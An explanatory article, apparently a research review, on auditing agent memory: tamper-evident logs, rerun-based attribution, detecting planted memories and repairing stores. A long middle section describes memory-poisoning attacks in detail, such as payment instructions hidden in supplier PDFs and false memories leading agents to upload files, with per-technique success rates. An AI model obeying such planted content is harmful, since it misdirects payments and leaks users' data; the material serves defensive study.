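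The format has some gaps as a record of memory. None of its seven action types covers writing, retrieving or deleting a memory, so a provider would have to log these as tool calls or register new types. Signatures are optional. Each session also has its own chain, so someone could delete a session without breaking the other chains. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, which would reveal that a session was missing.

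Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year. Outside timestamps are the slowest part, at 50 to 200 milliseconds each, so the draft recommends requesting them in batches.

Sharif's draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The August version gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is only Sharif's aim. The draft expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

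Several other proposals overlap with it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) deals with work that agents pass to one another. Hood (2026) has the log's operator sign the entries, so that an agent can't forge its own history. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the caller of a tool can sign the receipt as well. All three are also individual drafts. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), a request to discuss the subject at a meeting, was still marked "Proposed" in May.

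### What a signed log can prove

A log with signatures and outside copies can prove that specific content existed by a certain time and that someone signed it with a particular key. A provider can set its own clock wrongly, so the best evidence of the time is a timestamp from an outside service or the date when an outsider received the tree head. The signature can't show whether the owner or a thief used the key.

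The log can't prove that the content is true, because the software will sign a mistyped door code like any other. It also can't prove that the record is complete, because hashes reveal whether someone removed or altered an entry after an outsider saved the tree head, but not whether the agent failed to log an event. An auditor needs another source to find such gaps. If Alice's bank statement shows 12 payments by her agent and the log shows 11, the log is missing one.

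Finally, the log can't prove that a memory influenced a decision. Saidi's system issues a signed receipt for each search, listing the memories it returned and their order, but the receipt shows only that the plumber's account number was available to the agent.

### What trusted hardware could add

Signatures leave the provider in control of the signing key. This could change with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps programs and keys out of reach of the computer's operator. The environment can also issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. If the provider kept the logging program and its key there, Alice could use the attestation to confirm that the program only adds records, and the provider's staff couldn't take the key to sign a rewritten log.

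According to *Agent-OSI* (2026), attestation typically adds only a small delay to each call. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers can sometimes extract secrets through side channels, for example by measuring how long an operation takes. Another option, a zero-knowledge proof, can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. For neural networks, producing one takes orders of magnitude more time and memory than the computation itself, so these proofs aren't yet practical for large models.

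Researchers have designed ledgers that rely less on any single piece of hardware. *AQUAREUM* (2020) combines trusted hardware with a blockchain that holds the ledger's latest root, so a user can demand proof that any newer version extends it. *Pirateship* (2026) gives users receipts they can show others as evidence that the ledger accepted a transaction. *Proof of Trusted Execution* (2025) requires matching attestations from several manufacturers' hardware, so a flaw in one company's chips isn't enough to forge a result.

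These three systems record transactions, and there is little direct evidence about agent memory. Ouyang and Hou mention hardware-held keys as a possible extension to MemLineage but didn't test them. A provider might also be able to restart the hardware with last week's copy of the log, so Alice would still need to keep the latest tree head.

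## Establishing which memories shaped a decision

A signed log can't show whether a memory affected what an agent did. Suppose a company uses an agent to buy packaging, and the agent orders from Northway, which charges a fifth more than the usual supplier, Carrow. The agent's memory store contains the note "Carrow delivers late". Carrow delivered late only once, in March, but a consolidation job dropped that detail. The company wants to know whether the note caused the expensive order, because correcting it won't help if the agent had some other reason.

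### Four questions about one order

The company has four questions to answer, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Finding in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the store at the time? | A dated snapshot, or a log of changes that includes their content | The store held the note on Tuesday |
| What did the search return? | A retrieval log with the query, the results and their order | The note came third of five results |
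| What reached the model? | The exact text of the context | The context included the note |
| What changed the decision? | Reruns with and without the note | The agent chooses Northway less often without it |

A stored note may not affect a decision. The agent's search can miss it, or the software can drop it after the search returns it, for example to keep the context within a length limit. Even a note that reaches the model can fail to influence its output.

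A log of the agent's outputs, such as its orders and messages, is not enough to answer any of these questions, because the same order could result from the note, a manager's instruction, an old price list or the model's own preference. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the harm that altered memories cause, gives a limit on what anyone can infer from observation alone. Suppose two memories are equally likely to be responsible, and *d* measures how differently the observations would turn out in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Any method will pick the wrong memory at least (1 − *d*)/2 of the time, which is half the time when *d* is 0.

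Software can record that an agent read a memory, but even finer logging can't establish whether the decision depended on that memory. That requires knowing what the agent would have decided without it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step of a run, rather than every word fragment, and using the rest of the budget to make the run replayable.

### Rebuilding the decision

To rerun Tuesday's decision, the company needs to have saved:

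- the exact context, including the developer's instructions and the order of the text
- the version of the memory store and of the search software
- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary
- the result of every tool call, such as the prices the agent looked up

If the company didn't save the store on Tuesday, it can rebuild that day's version from an earlier copy. Suppose the last snapshot dates from Sunday night and the agent placed the order on Tuesday at 10:14. The company applies every change recorded up to 10:14 on Tuesday to a copy of the snapshot, then compares the hash of the result with the hash logged at that time. The log has to include the content of each change. If it held only hashes, as Sharif's draft format does for inputs and outputs, the company could verify a rebuilt store but would have no way to rebuild it.

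The company should first rerun the decision with nothing changed. If the agent rarely chooses Northway, either the reconstruction is missing something or Tuesday's order was an unusual outcome.

The next step is to remove the note from either the saved context or the memory store. Deleting it from the saved context leaves everything else the model read the same, while deleting it from the store and searching again may also bring another memory into the context. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for investigating agents after an attack, edits the saved context if the system logged which memories it retrieved, and repeats the search if it didn't. Editing the context tests the effect of the note's text, while repeating the search comes closer to testing what the agent would have done if it had never kept the note.

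The same claim may also reach the model by another route, such as an old transcript. If the company leaves that copy, the agent may keep choosing Northway after the note is removed, and the note will look harmless. Zou and colleagues closed such routes before comparing altered memories with clean ones. When they reopened the routes, the altered content had a larger measured effect, but part of that effect didn't come through the memory store.

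The reruns should stop before the agent sends a real order. The company can reuse saved tool results as long as the agent makes the same calls. But without the note, the agent might ask Carrow for a quote, which it didn't do on Tuesday, so the company would have no saved reply. The company would then have to simulate the supplier or count the run as unresolved.

### What the supplier reruns show

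Suppose the company runs the decision 50 times with each of four versions of the context.

| The note in the context | Runs that chose Northway |
|---|---|
| Present: "Carrow delivers late" | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Absent | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Corrected: "Carrow delivered late once, in March" | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Replaced by an unrelated note of the same length | 11 of 50 (22%) |

With the note, the agent chose Northway 70 percentage points more often than without it. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

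1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points either side, so the true difference is probably between 56 and 84 points. The note therefore has a large effect on this decision. The corrected version brings the rate down almost as far as deleting the note, so the company can keep the information about March.

The reruns are weaker evidence about Tuesday's order in particular, because the agent sometimes chooses Northway without the note. If the percentages are accurate, 90 of 100 such decisions would go to Northway with the note and 20 without it. At most 20 of the 90 would have gone to Northway regardless, so the note made the difference in at least 70 of them, or 78%. It made the difference in at most 80, or 89%, because only 80 of the 100 decisions would have gone elsewhere without it.

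The test includes an unrelated note because adding any text can change what an agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that learn from past tasks, using 13 models and nine sets of tasks. One system stored only condensed lessons. Removing these lessons made the agent less successful at using websites, but corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, made little difference. An auditor who only compared results with and without the lessons would have attributed the benefit to their content, when it may have come from having some text there. Agents were usually much more sensitive to the content of full records of earlier tasks. If the agent had sent 40 of 50 orders to Northway when given the unrelated note, the company would have had little reason to blame the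 claim about Carrow.

Counting changed decisions also ignores how much each one costs. Zou and colleagues measure this with counterfactual memory regret, the average increase in loss when an altered memory replaces a clean one:

regret = average of (loss with altered memory − loss with clean memory)

The researchers define loss as the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet. In one task, the agent had to email a client a summary and a file of minutes, and three equally weighted checks covered the recipient, the summary and the attachment. The researchers ran 30 pairs, five for each of six memory designs. In every pair, the agent passed all three checks with the clean memory. With the altered memory, it sent the correct material to the wrong recipient, so the regret was 1/3.

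They also tested whether the altered detail caused the harm they had measured. Removing it lowered the regret by 0.34, while removing a comparable but irrelevant detail lowered it by 0.02, which could be due to chance. The company could measure its loss in money. If Northway costs €200 more per order, a note that raises the chance of choosing it by 70 percentage points adds an average of €140 per order.

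### How reruns can mislead

A single rerun proves very little because, as *ConMem* (2026) points out, a model's output can vary even when its memory doesn't. With the rates in the supplier case, one run with the note and one without would end in the same choice 26% of the time, hiding a large effect. If the note had no effect and the agent chose Northway half the time, the two runs would still differ half the time, falsely suggesting an effect. Even ten runs of each version would leave a margin of error of about 31 points. The company should fix the number of runs beforehand so that it can't stop as soon as the results look convincing.

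Duplicate memories can hide an effect no matter how many runs the company does. Suppose the agent's weekly summary also says that Carrow delivers late. If the company removes only the note or only the summary, the remaining one still steers the agent to Northway. Each memory therefore seems to have no effect, though removing both would cut the rate at which the agent chooses Northway from 90% to 20%. *MemCredit* (2026) and *MeClear* (2026) both describe this problem and address it by testing a memory alongside different sets of other memories.

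Testing every combination of just ten retrieved memories 50 times each would take 51,200 runs, because there are 1,024 combinations. *MeClear* instead samples different orders in which to add the memories and averages the change that each memory makes. This estimates the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In the supplier case, whichever copy of the claim comes first adds 70 points and the other adds nothing, so each receives 35. These scores show that both copies matter, but they can't be used to predict that deleting only one would change nothing. An approach that needs fewer runs is to use the lineage graph to find everything derived from the same source, search for other notes that make the same claim, and remove them all together.

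*MemAudit* shows how much this can matter. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, attacks that relied on planted memories succeeded 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues replayed the harmful answers with one memory removed at a time, then deleted the memories that seemed most responsible. This cut the success rate to 32%. Adding a check for memories that contradict similar ones cut it to zero when a fifth of the stored memories were planted. When a quarter were planted, 60% of attacks succeeded even with both methods. According to the researchers, the planted memories had begun to support one another, so removing a few had little effect.

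Reruns also depend on the original model being available. If the provider has retired that version, the company can test only a successor. The successor may well respond to the note differently, since *MemCalib* (2026) found that leading models often give a memory too much or too little influence. The company can check whether the successor chooses Northway about as often in the original context, but two models can make the same choice for different reasons. It's safer to run the tests soon after a disputed decision, and to ask the provider in advance how long each version will remain available.

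### How well attribution works

An auditor who has only a bad outcome and a long record of the run faces a harder task than the company, which began with a suspected cause. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic methods on 1,349 agent runs, each labelled with one main cause. In one run, an instruction in the agent's memory later led it to disclose banking records.

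The more accurate method removes each earlier part of the run in turn and calculates how much less likely the model would be to produce the same action. It ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs. Combining the published results by distance shows that it was right 92% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 30% of the time when the cause came earlier. A memory that the agent reads at the start of a long task would belong to the second group. The other method, which adds the parts in order and looks for the largest increase in likelihood, was right in 36.9% of runs.

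These figures cover instructions and tool results as well as memories. Language models helped write the labels, and some runs have more than one plausible explanation, so a method can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The methods are best used to choose which memories to test with full reruns.

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, as many do, a company can't avoid reruns by comparing success rates across thousands of ordinary decisions that used different memories. The comparison can't reveal how much any memory contributes. Suppose an agent always retrieves two memories and succeeds 70% of the time. It might succeed 50% of the time with no memories and gain 10 percentage points from each, or succeed 30% of the time with none and gain 20 points from each. In general, if the agent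 always retrieves *k* memories, adding *s* to the value of each and subtracting *ks* from the success rate without memories leaves every predicted success rate unchanged, so collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help.

Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log was enough to calculate the value of even one memory. Varying the number of memories retrieved, sharing one store between questions and sometimes retrieving relevant but neglected memories can fix this. On one collection of questions, these changes raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But the values are averages over many tasks, so the company would still need reruns to explain Tuesday's order.

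### What current systems and benchmarks lack

Wang and colleagues' June 2026 survey of 71 works suggests that most agents are poorly prepared for this kind of investigation. Few systems both kept detailed records and used them for several purposes, such as checking claims, diagnosing failures and recovering from errors. Memory systems such as MemGPT and Generative Agents produce plenty of material to trace, but usually don't do any of these things themselves. The survey also found few reports of logs protected against alteration.

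None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tested the complete chain of records and relations behind an agent's behaviour. Those designed to test memory also lacked labelled attacks, so they can't measure whether a defence stops a false memory from influencing an action. The usual score, the share of correct answers, may hardly change even when a defence works, because a planted memory may affect only a few questions.

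The survey isn't exhaustive. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and nobody independently repeated their selection or coding. Their comparison lists only each system's main use, so it may understate what some systems can do.

### The agent's stated reasons

If the company asks the agent why it chose Northway, the agent composes a new explanation from its context, which now includes the order it is explaining. It might answer that Northway delivers more reliably, but it has no record of the calculation that produced the choice.

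Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is better evidence, because the outcome can't have influenced it. But it's still the model's own account and may leave out what mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. So the company can't conclude that the note had no effect just because the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

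Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test. If the agent mentions reliable delivery, the company can correct the note about Carrow and rerun the decision. A fall from 90% to 24% would support the agent's explanation. The company can rule out some explanations without a rerun. If the agent says that Northway was cheaper, the saved prices contradict it. If it cites a note that wasn't in its context, it can't have relied on that note at the time.

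### When several companies hold the records

Suppose the purchasing agent had asked another firm's agent to collect quotes, and that agent recommended Northway. Alice's employer could check its own logs and find nothing wrong, because the false note would be in the other firm's memory store.

The draft architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, published in May 2026, would make such a decision easier to trace. The user's software, each agent and each outside service would log their own part of the work, using four types of record.

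| Record | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies and approvals | A manager asks for 500 boxes |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The purchasing agent lets the other firm's agent request quotes but not buy |
| Authorisation change | Permission granted, narrowed, withdrawn or expired | The manager raises the spending limit |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | Northway receives the order |

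A shared "audit context" would link these records. It would travel with each request, for example in the header of a web request, and contain an identifier for the whole job, references to earlier events, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. An auditor could then collect every record with the same identifier and reconstruct the chain without a central system monitoring every company. No participant may remove or reorder earlier participants in the chain.

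Services would record each request as they received it, not as the agent reported it. If the purchasing agent logged an order for 500 boxes and Northway's record showed 5,000, the auditor would see the discrepancy. The draft also calls for an auditing service separate from the agent.

The May version expired on 19 November 2026. None of its four record types is specifically for reading or writing a memory, so the records might show that the other firm's agent recommended Northway without showing the note behind the recommendation. Alice's employer would know from the records which firm to ask, but that firm could answer only if it had saved its agent's context and could still run the same model. The employer could require both in the contract, along with reruns when a decision is disputed.

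## Finding planted memories and repairing the store

The note about Carrow was an honest mistake, but a rival supplier could have planted one like it. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. The attacker has to succeed only once, because the content stays in memory. If Alice's agent saves a false account number for her plumber, every later session that retrieves the note starts from the wrong number, even if the web page it came from has disappeared.

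### How planted memories get in

Early research focused on attackers who could write to a shared knowledge base. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker adds a few records that the agent's search returns when a request contains a particular trigger. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned.

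In MINJA (2025), the attacker used only ordinary conversation to get the agent to save harmful records, and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. This is a particular risk for shared agents, because the agent can save a memory from one person's conversation and later retrieve it when responding to someone else.

An outsider who can't talk to an agent can still plant a memory in it through a document or web page that it reads while working for someone else. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who puts payment instructions in a supplier's PDF and marks them as valid until 30 June. If the agent saves the instructions without the date, it may still follow them when it pays an invoice in July.

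*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes by which outside text becomes a memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, decide on its own to keep a fact, carry the text over when it compresses a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a skill (harmful skills need separate tests).

### How often an attack succeeds

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks, and ran it on the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that involved a web page, email, file or other outside text containing an attack. The researchers then checked the memory store for the planted instruction. If they found it, they opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the agent followed the instruction.

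A planted memory harms Alice only if the agent both saves it and later uses it. The researchers measured later use only in cases where the agent had saved the memory, so the share of all attacks that succeed is

P(success) = P(saved) × P(used, once saved)

The table multiplies their rates for each kind of attack.

| What the attack does | OpenClaw: saved | Used once saved | Succeeded | Hermes: saved | Used once saved | Succeeded |
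|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives compression | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Presents a false fact as useful knowledge | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invents a past success for the agent to copy | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
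| Adds a harmful step to a skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

Looking at only the save rate or only the success rate can be misleading. OpenClaw saved the second kind of attack almost four times as often as the first, but the two succeeded about equally often. On average, it saved 34% of planted memories, but only about 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its stored notes at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. These rates also apply only if the user later asks about a related subject, which may never happen.

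In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval as a separate stage. They used an automated search to find attack wording that worked across many documents, then tested it on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. Some false memories concerned how the assistant should talk to the user, and others were meant to cause an action, such as uploading files to the attacker. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about how to talk to the user and 91.5% of those meant to cause an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

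Once a model had retrieved a false memory of the second kind for a related request, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests. The 60% was Claude's rate, and it sounds alarming until the earlier stages come in. Claude saved 6.5% of these memories and the search retrieved 94% of those in the store, so the estimated success rate is

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 4%

This is an estimate because the researchers tested the stages on different samples. Their own combined rates ranged from 3% to 66% across six models for actions, and from 41% to 74% for conversations. When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, no model's rate exceeded 5%.

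The researchers also tried attacks on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that real products were vulnerable, but the researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so an ordinary attacker couldn't expect a 96% success rate. Dash and colleagues also cite reported incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

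### Screening text before the agent saves it

An operator can scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors that do this. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks that contained a recognisable command but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records.

Telling the model to be careful gives uneven results. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 not to form memories from outside content, it still saved 94.6% of the false memories about conversations. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut this to 1.2%. It also cut the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, to 6.2%, but that rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

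A false statement may contain nothing suspicious for a scanner to find. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) demonstrated this on Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. For each of 120 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark, Karunanidhi added three short chat exchanges that repeated a wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the added exchanges gave the number as 15. A model wrote the exchanges in a single attempt, with no tuning against the system's search.

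Aegis's screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test but let through all 360 false exchanges. Although those exchanges made up only 1.2% of the store, the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A better scanner probably wouldn't have helped, because it would need the correct number of playlists to detect a false claim that the user has 15.

### Ranking outside content lower

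Aegis also considers where a memory came from when it ranks search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content, so a memory from the user starts with an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An outside memory can overcome this if its similarity is higher by more than 0.105/0.60 = 0.175. The false exchanges used the same key words as the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar than the genuine evidence. With this ranking, accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from having no defence.

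Karunanidhi then changed the two weights to 0.45 and 0.35. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but the new weights excluded nearly all outside content, true or false. One of the user's own memories with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.47, while an outside memory scores at most 0.45, even if it matches the question perfectly.

In a test without an attack, Karunanidhi labelled the memories containing the correct answers as outside content. The search returned none of them for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The agent usually replied that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a wrong answer. But if Alice's plumber emailed to say he was coming on Thursday, her agent could save the message and never find it again.

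Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of the context that outside content can fill, while reserving some space for it, but hasn't tested this. Ouyang and Hou's origin rules, like Louck's, restrict only what outside content can authorise, so they avoid hiding useful messages but wouldn't correct the number of playlists.

### Comparing related memories

*A-MemGuard* (2025) checks memories against one another. When the agent retrieves several related memories, a model infers the conclusion each one leads to, and the software filters out any whose reasoning differs from the rest. The software also stores a "lesson" about each failure it detects, to help the agent avoid repeating the mistake. If the agent retrieves five notes of recent orders from Carrow and a planted note that Carrow has closed, this method has a good chance of catching the planted one.

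*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. The defense depends on false memories being in the minority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with consistent false entries until the true ones look like the exceptions. Karunanidhi's three false exchanges could have the same effect wherever the truth appeared only once. If the store holds only one note on a subject, the defense has no other notes to compare it with.

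The timing of a check also affects how much processing it requires. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports a delay of about 2 milliseconds per entry for its detector, which examines each memory before the agent saves it. A-MemGuard has to repeat its comparison at every search, and the work grows with the number of memories retrieved.

### Asking a person to approve memories

Alice can catch some false statements that software can't, because she knows how many playlists she has. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested human review on agents that learned to use Microsoft Office. The agents practised on 50 tasks and wrote notes about what they had learned. Experts then corrected the notes and made them read-only. On PowerPoint tasks, one agent's success rate rose from 25% without notes to 47% with unchecked notes and 52% with corrected ones.

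In a separate security test, the researchers gave an agent 60 harmful instructions, such as never to ask before deleting old versions of files. Automatic filters kept 47 of them out of memory, and the reviewers found and removed the other 13. That is a small sample, though, and reviewers who miss a fifth of harmful notes would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 13.

Reviewing a note took 72 seconds unaided and 8.4 seconds with a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases. At the faster speed, an agent that writes 1,000 notes a day would create about two hours and 20 minutes of daily review. The researchers reviewed all the notes in one batch before deployment. An agent whose notes were then frozen couldn't learn Alice's new door code. If it instead asked her to approve each new note, she might soon start approving them without reading.

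It makes more sense to ask Alice only about notes that draw on outside content and could affect payments, access or standing instructions. The request should show where the information came from. Alice can't tell whether an account number is correct by looking at it, but if she sees that it came from a web page she has never visited, she can phone the plumber to check.

### A repair procedure

Suppose Alice's agent read a web page on Monday that gave a false account number for her plumber, and saved the number in a note. On Tuesday, consolidation copied the number into her profile and a weekly summary. On Wednesday, Alice deleted her old door code and removed Ben from the Home project. On Thursday, the agent paid €180 into the false account, and on Friday the plumber asked for his money. The operator last took a snapshot on Sunday night, and the agent has saved 60 memories since then.

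The operator should work through these steps:

1. Stop all new writes, including background consolidation, and suspend payments and messages. Keep a copy of the store and its logs as evidence.
2. Identify the planted entry. Rerun the payment decision with and without each suspect note, then search for the same account number and for anything else saved from that web page.
3. Follow the lineage graph forwards to find every descendant, here the profile entry and the summary.
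4. Restore Sunday's snapshot, or repair only the affected entries.
5. Test the result before allowing new writes.
6. List everything the agent did outside the store because of the false number.

If the operator skips the first step, the agent may make new copies of the number while someone is looking for the old ones.

### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring Sunday's snapshot is certain to remove Monday's false number, including any copy that the lineage graph missed. But it would also discard 57 good memories and bring back the door code that Alice deleted, and it might let Ben into the Home project again.

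The restored store must therefore respect every deletion and access change made since the snapshot:

restored store = snapshot − (items deleted since then and their descendants), with current permissions

To do this, the operator needs a record of deletions and permissions that restoring the snapshot doesn't overwrite, and must apply that record before the agent can read the store. Alice should confirm any access granted after Monday, because the false memory might have led the agent to grant it. The operator can then check the 57 good memories and add them back.

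Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system that saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier state, and the software searches its descriptions of past versions for the best match. On LoCoMo, a set of long test conversations, it chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time. An operator who knows when a false entry was added should instead select the version by its number.

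Restoring the memory worked much better than telling a model to ignore later information. One model's answers scored 36.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers after a rollback, but only 2.3% when it was just given an instruction. However, ChronoMem's restore procedure loads the old snapshot and removes all later versions without reapplying deletions or access changes, so using it as described would bring back Alice's door code.

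### Repairing only what is affected

Selective repair would remove the false number from three memories and keep the other 57. An agent that attempts this itself may delete too much. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues ran 310 attacks on each of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. The researchers then gave a copy of each poisoned agent a general clean-up request that didn't identify the planted content.

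The agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of these cases, but they kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. With the same memory system, A-MEM, one combination of agent and model repaired 93% of cases and another only 21%, so a company should test the exact combination it plans to use. Each case ran only once per combination, and the judging model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

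In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use records of the agent's work to guide the repair. Their software builds a graph that links memories to the claims, plans, tool calls and answers that drew on them. It follows the links forwards from the faulty memories and keeps any result that also has an unaffected source. It then deletes the faulty memories, sets aside unsupported copies and redoes only the steps needed for a correct final answer.

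They tested this on 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, with the faulty memories already identified. After each successful repair, they repeated the user's last request in a fresh session to see whether the fault came back. The "lasting repairs" column shows the share of cases repaired multiplied by the share of those repairs that held.

| Method | Correct answer after repair | Fault came back | Lasting repairs | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
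|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole store | 41% | 20% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85% | 27% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| A model decides what to repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair, redoing most steps | 84% | 7% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair produced the most correct answers straight away, but it did slightly worse on lasting repairs than letting a model decide what to fix. Redoing most of the agent's steps gave the best lasting result but cost about four times as much. The extra model calls are probably worth it when a false memory has led to a payment.

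Faults returned most often when the agent had failed to delete or update an old memory. 78.1% of the successful repairs in these cases didn't last. The method did better in a second test with 50 cases of planted memories, most of which involved several planted memories. It repaired 68% of the cases, and the fault came back in only 5.9% of those repaired.

The main test provides little evidence about how well the software cleans up descendants. Of 143 memories that might have inherited a fault, the software judged that 141 had independent support, and it set none aside. Its rule is also lenient. If a travel plan fixes a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from a faulty memory. Alice's operator should therefore search the repaired store for the false number as well as using the graph.

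### Testing the repair

The agent may answer correctly immediately after the repair and still fail in a later session, so the operator should repeat the original request in new sessions, with varied wording, and run the tests again after the next consolidation. Even if 60 independent attempts all produce the right account number, the fault could still return in up to 4.9% of attempts, at 95% confidence. Payments in these tests should go to a simulated bank.

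The tests should also check that the agent still does what it should. A false memory can make an agent refuse legitimate requests. When Kwon tested three models with a stored note that wrongly described an administrator as someone who could only view files, all three refused requests they should have granted. Alice's operator should check that the agent can still pay the plumber's real account and recall the 57 good memories, that it no longer knows the deleted door code, and that Ben still has no access to Home.

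### Actions outside the store

Repairing the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The operator can search the action log from Monday onwards for every step whose context included the false number or anything derived from it, then give Alice a list of those steps.

| What the agent did | Can the operator undo it? | What Alice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid €180 into the false account | No, though the bank may recover the money | Report the payment to the bank and pay the plumber |
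| Told the plumber that he had been paid | No | Send a correction |
| Gave the false number to Ben's agent | Only if the operator also controls that agent's memory | Ask Ben to remove it and check his own payments |

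## Testing the lessons and skills an agent has taught itself

A stored lesson can cause harm even if nobody planted it and every fact behind it is true. Suppose the company's purchasing agent has placed ten orders for boxes, all for the warehouse in Lyon, and has written itself the rule "Send box orders to Lyon". The rule describes all ten orders correctly, but if the company opens a warehouse in Nantes and orders boxes for it, the agent may send them to Lyon. A random audit of factual notes wouldn't catch this, because the agent's history contains no orders for Nantes.

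### How experience becomes a rule

Some agents write a lesson after a single task. In Reflexion, a widely studied design, an agent that fails writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Other systems turn records of past runs into skills. A typical skill has a name, a description of when to use it and a list of steps, and the software adds it to the agent's context for later tasks.

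A single run rarely shows which steps the task required and which were specific to that run. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. When the system combined evidence from many runs, it produced five skills, and an agent using GPT-4o completed 99.3% of its tasks. When it made skills from each successful run separately, it produced 43 overlapping ones, and the agent completed 53.0%. Many of these skills suited only the run they came from, which made it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

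### Lessons about the wrong task

Agents can also misunderstand their own failures. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied records of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 50 of them the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. The researchers then measured how often it repeated itself:

repetition rate = near-copies of earlier reflections / (number of reflections − 1)

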